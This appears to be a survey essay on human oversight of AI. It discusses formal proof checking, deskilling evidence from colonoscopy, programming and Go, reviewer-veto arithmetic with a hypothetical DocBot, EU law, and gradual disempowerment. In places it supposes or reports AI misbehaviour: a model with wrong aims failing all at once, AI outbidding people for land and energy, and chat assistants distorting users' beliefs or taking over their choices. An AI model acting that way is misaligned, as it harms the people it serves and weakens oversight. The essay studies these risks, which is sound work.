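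Checking the statement is usually much easier than checking the proof, but it can still take a lot of work. In November 2026, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library. The AI company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups, and thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system could prove it. That is reasonable, since an error in the list would probably make the theorem false.

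Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

The work is easier for mathematicians who formalise their own results, because they already know what they mean to prove. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Taylor describes using AI and Lean to verify his papers and improve his research. This may be the clearest case where a person can rely on AI for work that would take too long to check by hand and still know exactly what that work has established.

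### Deciding what is worth doing

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that even a correct formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Claude took 11 days to write the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but mathematicians had no serious doubts about the theorem, and Buzzard is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof. Another team received AI-generated code for a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions. Cleaning up the code was more trouble than starting again, though the team still used AI to help.

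Correctness alone matters more for a new result. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and produced a written proof that Avigad and colleagues call mostly incomprehensible. The Lean version left little doubt that the proof was correct. Avigad and colleagues still prefer work such as OpenAI's result on the unit distance conjecture, in geometry, which added to mathematicians' understanding and has been built on by others. They are experts in formalisation defending careful formalisation, so others may value speed more. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better explanations and citations in future releases.

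None of this shows that people will always be better at deciding what matters. According to The Next Web, Anthropic tested how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score against the human researcher rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article says the test was about choosing a better step but then says Claude "matched" the human's judgment, so it is unclear whether the score measures agreement or superiority.

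People still seem to be better than models at choosing between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reported that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. Models have evidently not improved as much at this task as they have at proving theorems.

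But people also disagreed with the labels nearly a quarter of the time, and an expert's preference doesn't show which project researchers would have learned more from. If AI became better than the experts at choosing projects, the test would count its better choices as mistakes wherever the experts were wrong. To find out whether the AI's choices were better, researchers would have to carry out some of the projects the experts rejected.

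## Long-term studies of skill

Auditing an AI's decisions or judging its research plans takes skills that people have usually acquired by doing the work themselves. If AI takes over that work, people may lose the ability to check it. There is some evidence of this in medicine and programming, but professional Go players made better decisions after AI had overtaken them.

The worry that automation erodes skill is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants where designers automated what they could and left operators to watch the system and take over when it failed. Operators would need more skill than usual at that moment, because something had already gone wrong. But after months of watching, they would control the plant less precisely and remember less about how it behaved.

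Classroom teaching was a poor substitute for hands-on practice, since people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have the skills this gave them. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

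### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and the examination date determined whether it was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They also ran an analysis that included examinations done with AI.

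| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't record.

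Some of the decline could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more typical ones. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations with AI than of those before the tool arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. If lost skill explained the whole decline, these doctors would have become so much worse within three months that even the AI couldn't make up for it. A change in patients or workload seems at least as likely to have played a part.

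The endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they could probably still recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. Someone used to seeing growths marked on a screen may search less carefully when the marks are missing. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but either would leave adenomas undetected. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, so the doctors may have mostly missed less dangerous growths.

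### Programmers learning a new tool

People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and the assistant could write correct code for both. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

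The programmers who used AI scored about 50%, and the others scored about two thirds. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person would most need to find faults in AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

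Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

| How programmers used AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
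| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69% on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or capable. They also took the quiz right after the tasks, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, acknowledges that quiz results may not predict long-term skill.

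Programmers who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it, so the AI users seem to have had some idea of what they had missed. But people can't always judge their own learning reliably. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, cites research showing that students' confidence in their understanding of technical material correlates only weakly with how well they understand it.

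### Go and chess players who learned from AI

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best alternative. The quality of play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, but rose markedly after that victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

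Memorising AI moves can't explain the whole improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves also improved. By move 21, nearly every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 got better too. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line improved as well.

Players also left familiar sequences earlier. The first new move in a game had typically been 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's quality index, but after 2016 it was only 0.09 points worse.

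*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, points out that a program no stronger than human players could not have measured such an improvement, because it might not identify a better move. Other changes in professional Go may have contributed, but the timing makes AI the most likely main cause.

Chess players have also learned ideas from AI. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters got better at solving positions that illustrated these concepts. The group was small, and success on selected positions doesn't show that the players would use the ideas in tournaments.

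Neither study tested whether people could check the AI. A Go professional who now plays better may still be unable to spot a stronger program's mistakes.

### Why some people learn and others don't

Go professionals study with AI between games and then have to play without it, so they have a strong motive to understand what it shows them. The programmers received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as quickly as possible, so pasting in the AI's code was a sensible way to do the job.

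The Go players and endoscopists also differed in the feedback available to them. After a game, a Go program can show players how much each move hurt their position, while an endoscopist who misses an adenoma with the AI off may never find out. In most of the pooled experiments on AI advice, participants didn't learn the correct answers either.

An experiment with high school students shows that the tool's design matters, not only the kind of person who uses it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) reports that a standard ChatGPT interface raised students' grades in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered their grades in later exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints, leaving students some of the work, also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. Players who train with a chess computer in place of a training partner also still have to find the moves themselves.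 This training raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

People may also need some knowledge before AI can add to it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers that Yao describes, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a control group when they later worked without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their results were more often either good or poor. Workers at a call centre who had used an AI assistant were still faster when it was down than before they had it.

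Yao's study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data didn't show AI use directly, so the study relied on likely signs, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among most users, stronger signs after ChatGPT's release were associated with slightly slower improvement, a difference of about 6% of their average rating gain. Users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear slowdown. The prospect of such a contest may have made them practise properly, or the qualifying rounds may have excluded people who hadn't.

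### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that anyone responsible for overseeing AI should keep a minimum understanding of the task, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. The person must be able to find errors in a plausible answer, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. They use the term "empty oversight" for what happens below the threshold, when a person can still approve or reject the AI's work but no longer understands the task well enough to do so properly.

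One proposal is for institutions to test people's understanding periodically without AI. A doctor might review a patient's chart that contains planted errors, list the possible diagnoses, or decide whether incomplete evidence calls for a specialist. A programmer might explain a system's assumptions and find a deliberately inserted bug. If people fail, the institution can change how they work with the AI, add a second reviewer, or move the responsibility to a team with the necessary understanding.

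Lin and colleagues say that this requires less than being able to do the whole job by hand, and that a doctor, for example, needn't be able to diagnose patients without AI. But listing the possible diagnoses unaided is a large part of diagnosing. *Ascertaining Learning* argues that without a clear, limited check, verifying a piece of work takes full competence. A mathematician may therefore need much less understanding to verify a proof in Lean than a doctor needs to judge a treatment plan.

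Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly, because routine cases hide the loss of understanding until something unusual happens. They give no measurements of such a collapse and set no pass mark. The override arithmetic implies a sharp limit for a reviewer with a veto, who does more harm than good once she falls below the required odds. An auditor's value declines more gradually, as she catches a smaller share of errors. Bodkin and colleagues designed their comprehension audits partly because the proposal doesn't specify a process for stopping work after a failed test.

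### What unaided practice costs

Practicing without AI on real patients does more harm as the AI improves. Suppose a hospital handles 100,000 cases a year, and its doctors are right 80% of the time without AI. If they decide 2% of cases alone to stay in practice, they will make about 200 more mistakes a year than a tool that is right 90% of the time, and about 380 more than one that is right 99% of the time.

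Preparing for outages wouldn't justify that. If the tool were unavailable for 1% of cases at the hospital and lack of practice had lowered doctors' accuracy from 80% to 70%, they would make 100 extra mistakes a year.

Faults in the tool are a better reason for doctors to practise. An update that made it wrong in a further 5% of cases would cause about 420 mistakes a month. If this happened once a year, practice would be worthwhile if it helped doctors notice the fault a month sooner. If it happened once in five years, they would have to notice it four to five months sooner. A sampling audit might reveal such a large fault within weeks, but only if the auditors could still recognise a wrong diagnosis. The hospital could therefore focus the practice on a small group of auditors.

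Doctors could practice while avoiding most of the harm to patients. They could diagnose some cases before seeing the tool's answer, with the hospital using the tool's answer for treatment, or they could work on old cases with known outcomes. At ten minutes each, 2,000 cases a year would take about 333 hours. Doctors would also get feedback, although those who learn from the tool may learn its mistakes. Bainbridge recommended training on simulators if a short period of manual control in each shift was impractical. She warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies for solving problems.

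Voluntary practice without AI may not work. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in a second pilot study with stricter warnings. The World Economic Forum article compares knowledge workers with pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot, and proposes that institutions require similar practice.

### What researchers haven't studied

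None of these studies varied the amount of unaided practice professionals got and then measured how well they caught an AI's errors, so it is unknown how much practice would be enough. The studies also did not test whether endoscopists recover their earlier detection rate after a few weeks without AI.

The colonoscopy study covers the three months after AI was introduced, and the programming experiment lasted about an hour. The Go and Codeforces records cover years, but they come from competitions, where people have unusually strong reasons to maintain their own skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence on clinicians' skills after exposure to AI, the Polish colonoscopy study. Norwegian researchers have since run a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which includes doctors with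 different levels of experience.

That still leaves out radiologists, general physicians, judges and the researchers who supervise AI agents. The largest gap is people who have used AI since the start of their training. The Polish endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they resemble the former manual operators in Bainbridge's plants, who learned the work before it was automated. A doctor who has never worked without AI may have much less skill to fall back on, and finding out would take years.

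## Reasons for human judgment other than accuracy

Suppose the doctors at BetterTogether review 1,000 of DocBot's treatment plans, of which 900 are right. They correct 30 of the 100 bad plans but replace 50 of the good ones with wrong ones, so 20 more patients would get the right treatment without the review. Anyone who wants to keep the review needs a reason other than accuracy, and that reason has to make sense to the 50 patients who got the wrong treatment because a doctor changed their plan.

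### Deferring to a better judge

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends preemptionism, the view that when an authority is more reliable than you are, its belief should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines what this view would mean for AI. The main argument for preemptionism is based on track records. If DocBot is right more often than the doctor, she does best by adopting its answer, and any compromise with her own opinion risks making her less accurate.

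Critics reply that an authority can miss something known to the person deferring to it. Jennifer Lackey adds that people who have learned to set their own reasons aside will struggle to notice when they are trusting the wrong authority. Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy object that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. Lange thinks these problems are worse with AI. A doctor can often tell when a colleague is hesitating or contradicting himself, but an AI may give no such sign and no reasons the doctor can follow.

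Lange proposes that the doctor treat the AI's answer as a weighty reason alongside her own. She defers by default, but holds back or reconsiders in four situations:

- The case lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- She has evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider, such as a broken leg.

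These four rules are sensible, but they all concern the risk that the AI is wrong, and none is a reason to accept a less accurate answer. The choice between Lange's view and Zagzebski's also depends on how well people weigh evidence. The doctors in the dermatology study scored lower than the tool they consulted, so they would have done better on those questions by simply deferring to it.

Lange hopes that looking for reasons not to defer will maintain experts' skills. It might help, but checking for four warning signs gives experts much less practice than making a diagnosis.

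### Choices with no correct answer

Suppose DocBot predicts that an operation will give a patient two more years of life, with a one in five chance of lasting pain. Whether he should have it depends on how much he minds pain and what he wants to do with the two years. DocBot's 90% record doesn't cover that question, because an answer can be checked only against what he cares about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly argue of AI assistants in general that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant that substitutes its own values risks disempowering them, however good its intentions.

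But this argument supports the patient's judgment, not the doctor's, because a doctor who chooses for him also substitutes her values for his. The argument doesn't justify her overruling DocBot on the size of the risk either, since that is a question of fact.

A harder objection is that people are often unsure what they want. An AI that knew a patient's past choices might predict what he would choose with a clear head better than his family could, or than he could himself on a bad day. That prediction may be the best guide available if he is unconscious, but if he is awake, the surgeon still has to ask him. She needs his permission to operate, and even a correct prediction that he would agree does not give it to her.

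### Someone to answer for the decision

A patient who has been harmed may want an explanation, an apology or a different decision. A doctor can explain what she considered, and she can lose her licence if she was careless. Nobody can discipline an AI system such as DocBot in that way. According to In-Mind, people also tend to think a person is easier to communicate with and perhaps to persuade.

The 50 patients with spoiled plans also have a complaint, because the hospital discarded the right answer for each of them. Wanting a human to be responsible is a poor justification to give someone who has lost a kidney.

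The hospital can also be accountable without giving a doctor the final word on every plan. It could take responsibility for DocBot as it does for its laboratory equipment, pay compensation when DocBot causes harm, and provide a doctor who can explain a plan and reconsider it at the patient's request. This would keep people involved where patients want them and reduce needless overrides.

A veto can even make accountability worse. Suppose the doctor has three minutes per plan, can't see how DocBot reached its answer, and has to justify every override to a manager. If she signs off on a bad plan, she takes the blame, while the hospital and DocBot's maker escape it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It is fair to hold the doctor responsible for a decision only if she had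 the time, information and authority to make a different one.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules for health data are stricter, so AutoMedica would normally need each patient's explicit consent or a specific law in the public interest, however accurate DocBot is.

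BetterTogether can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a doctor click "approve". The World Economic Forum article explains that regulators don't accept a token review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would let a company call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states left this change out. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*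 that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. Parliament should have its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides adopt a new text.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns how companies build and use "high-risk" AI, such as systems for hiring or law enforcement. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use, so as to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

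- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely.

If a system identifies people remotely, for instance from their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border control, where a false match could be especially harmful.

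Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a related duty on training, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

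On its face, Article 14 requires that somebody be able to step in, but not that a doctor approve every plan or improve on DocBot's accuracy. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is "effective". One practical test would be to ask a hospital how many bad plans its reviewers correct and how many good ones they spoil. BetterTogether's figures would show that its reviewers could intervene but were doing more harm than good.

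### How oversight can excuse a bad system

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that these policies can be worse than useless. He surveyed 41 of them and concluded that people are unable to do the oversight expected of them. In his view, the policies then legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because the promise of human review seems to address critics' concerns.

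Suppose a city wants software that scores how likely parents are to neglect their children, and critics call it inaccurate and biased. The city promises that a social worker will review every score. It then starts using the software, although nobody has shown that social workers can tell which scores are wrong. When a wrong score harms a family, the city can blame the social worker, and the software company can say that it only gave advice.

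Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that doing so is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a person is involved. Even a purely symbolic human role can make the process feel familiar, as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone.

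Green's critique is most convincing for systems that don't work well. If DocBot is better than the doctors, a symbolic doctor may reassure patients enough that they accept good treatment they would otherwise have refused, though the hospital would still be misleading them about who makes the decisions. People also don't always fail as overseers. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline whose software had shown staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

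### Insurance against shared failures

The hotline staff gave some protection against a fault that nobody had planned for. Such protection matters more when many institutions use the same model. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has its own model, with a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. On average, one hospital a year will have a fault. If all 100 share one model, the average is the same, but in about one year in a hundred they will all have the fault at once. In that year, no unaffected hospital can take the patients, and no hospital has normal results that would reveal the fault by comparison.

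A model with the wrong aims is a worse danger, because all its copies could fail when failure would do the most harm. Doctors make more mistakes than DocBot, but they are unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same time.

But to get this protection, BetterTogether makes 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 patients, or 2,000 a year if it treats 100,000. The protection also works only if doctors notice the failure. Random audits, a second model from another company, and doctors who can take over in an emergency would provide some of the same protection with fewer mistakes. But Shi and colleagues' tests suggest that a second model can't fully replace people.

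Audits after the fact are too late when an action is quick, irreversible and very harmful. Requiring a person's approval is easier to justify before a missile launch than before a routine prescription, because a few needless refusals to launch usually do much less harm than one wrong launch. The person still needs some way to recognise a bad launch order.

### Running one's own life

Some people would rather make their own choices even if a machine would choose better. Someone who picks a career, regrets it and starts again may value having found her own way, which she couldn't have done by following correct instructions.

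This is a strong reason to let people run their own lives, but a weak one for giving professionals power over other people's. A doctor may find it satisfying to use her judgment, but her satisfaction doesn't justify giving a patient the wrong drug. If anything, the argument supports letting patients choose between AutoMedica and BetterTogether.

Accuracy is also part of being in control. Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might falsely convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. A resident who rejects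 accurate advice about the forest can also end up with less control, because her beliefs about it may then be inaccurate.

Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference or loss of skill as disempowering in itself, giving the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. This seems right for navigation, but their definition covers what happens to people, not what they can do. A person whose AI arranged her whole life as she would have wished could therefore count as fully empowered without ever making a decision. Anyone who cares about making her own decisions will think this definition leaves something out.

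### How reasonable delegations add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Companies and governments would hand work and decisions to AI because it did them better or more cheaply. Each step could be reasonable, but together the steps could leave people with little influence.

The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and boycott, and partly because institutions need them. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep its citizens productive and content, but one funded by taxes on AI companies has much less reason to. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US economic output at around 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would have less income to spend and strikes would lose their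 force.

Competition would make it hard to stop companies from replacing people with AI. Companies that insisted on strict human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. The winners could spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. In the milder outcome, people stay well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

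Better results in each case don't refute this argument. A hospital may be right to drop its doctors' review for its patients' sake, but the combined effect of many such decisions could still be bad.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' let technology drive events while people barely react. In their account, he argues, feedback only makes the problem worse. Real societies also push back, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins it. Similarly, fear of being replaced could cause a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before AI is able to replace everyone.

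Jedlička is probably right that events would go less smoothly than the scenario suggests. But Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. To answer them, he would have to show that opposition is likely to succeed, which is harder than showing that it is likely to occur. A conflict over AI could also leave people with less influence than before.

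### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for early signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models sorted the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read private chats. The study mostly measures disempowerment "potential", meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, whether or not it did.

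| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that someone had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, health and wellness | about 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | below 1% |

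In some conversations, people repeatedly asked an AI what to say to a romantic partner, and it wrote complete messages and told them when to send them. Some people who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the AI.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave ratings could explain this. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, so training a model on such ratings may teach it to take over more of people's choices.

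The 8% figure needs particular caution. Claude's severity ratings were within one level of people's ratings more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels. If Claude confused "mild" with "moderate", its rating would still be within one level, but that boundary decides whether a conversation counts towards the 8%.

The study is only weak evidence about gradual disempowerment, although two of its four authors also worked on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues that describes it. The study rates software development, about 40% of the conversations, as one of the safest uses, but handing over paid work is central to gradual disempowerment. Neither low rates of distorted beliefs among programmers nor more distorted conversations about relationships would show whether programmers are keeping their influence over the economy.

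### Control over goals and control over each decision

People can control a goal without controlling each decision, as a taxi passenger does by choosing the destination and leaving the route to the driver. A patient could tell DocBot that he would rather be alert than free of pain, and let it work out the doses. A hospital could decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one missed cancer, and let DocBot apply that rule to every scan.

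But the passenger can look out of the window and get out of the car. A hospital needs equivalent safeguards, such as audits that show whether DocBot is following the hospital's priorities and another way to treat patients if it isn't. Without them, the hospital can set goals for DocBot but do little to enforce them.

People also learn what their goals are by making decisions. The patient may care less about being alert once the pain starts. The hospital's board may change its mind about false alarms after meeting a healthy woman who had needless surgery. People therefore need to keep deciding some cases because they raise questions of value, even if DocBot is certain of the facts. Selective automation would miss many of these cases if it left people only the ones where the AI is unsure.

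Control over goals can also fade while people still formally have it. Suppose the board first lets DocBot write treatment plans, and the plans become more accurate. It then has DocBot write the quarterly report on how patients are doing, since DocBot can read every record. Later it asks DocBot to suggest new priorities, and the suggestions are good. The board still votes on each one. But after ten years, nearly everything its members know about the hospital comes from DocBot, so they would struggle to recognise a bad suggestion. They would also struggle to refuse one, because the doctors can't run the wards without DocBot.

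Letting doctors veto individual plans would not have prevented this. The board needed information about patients that didn't come through DocBot, and staff who could manage without DocBot. With both, a hospital could probably give up control over most individual decisions and still control its goals.

It is less clear that a whole society could keep its influence while leaving decisions to AI. A taxi driver takes passengers where they want to go because she needs the fare. If AI could supply everything people now contribute, people could influence what happens only through votes, property and law, and only while whoever controlled the AI respected these institutions. A veto at one hospital would do little to protect that influence. BetterTogether would accept 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 patients, and its competitors could still hand their decisions to AI.
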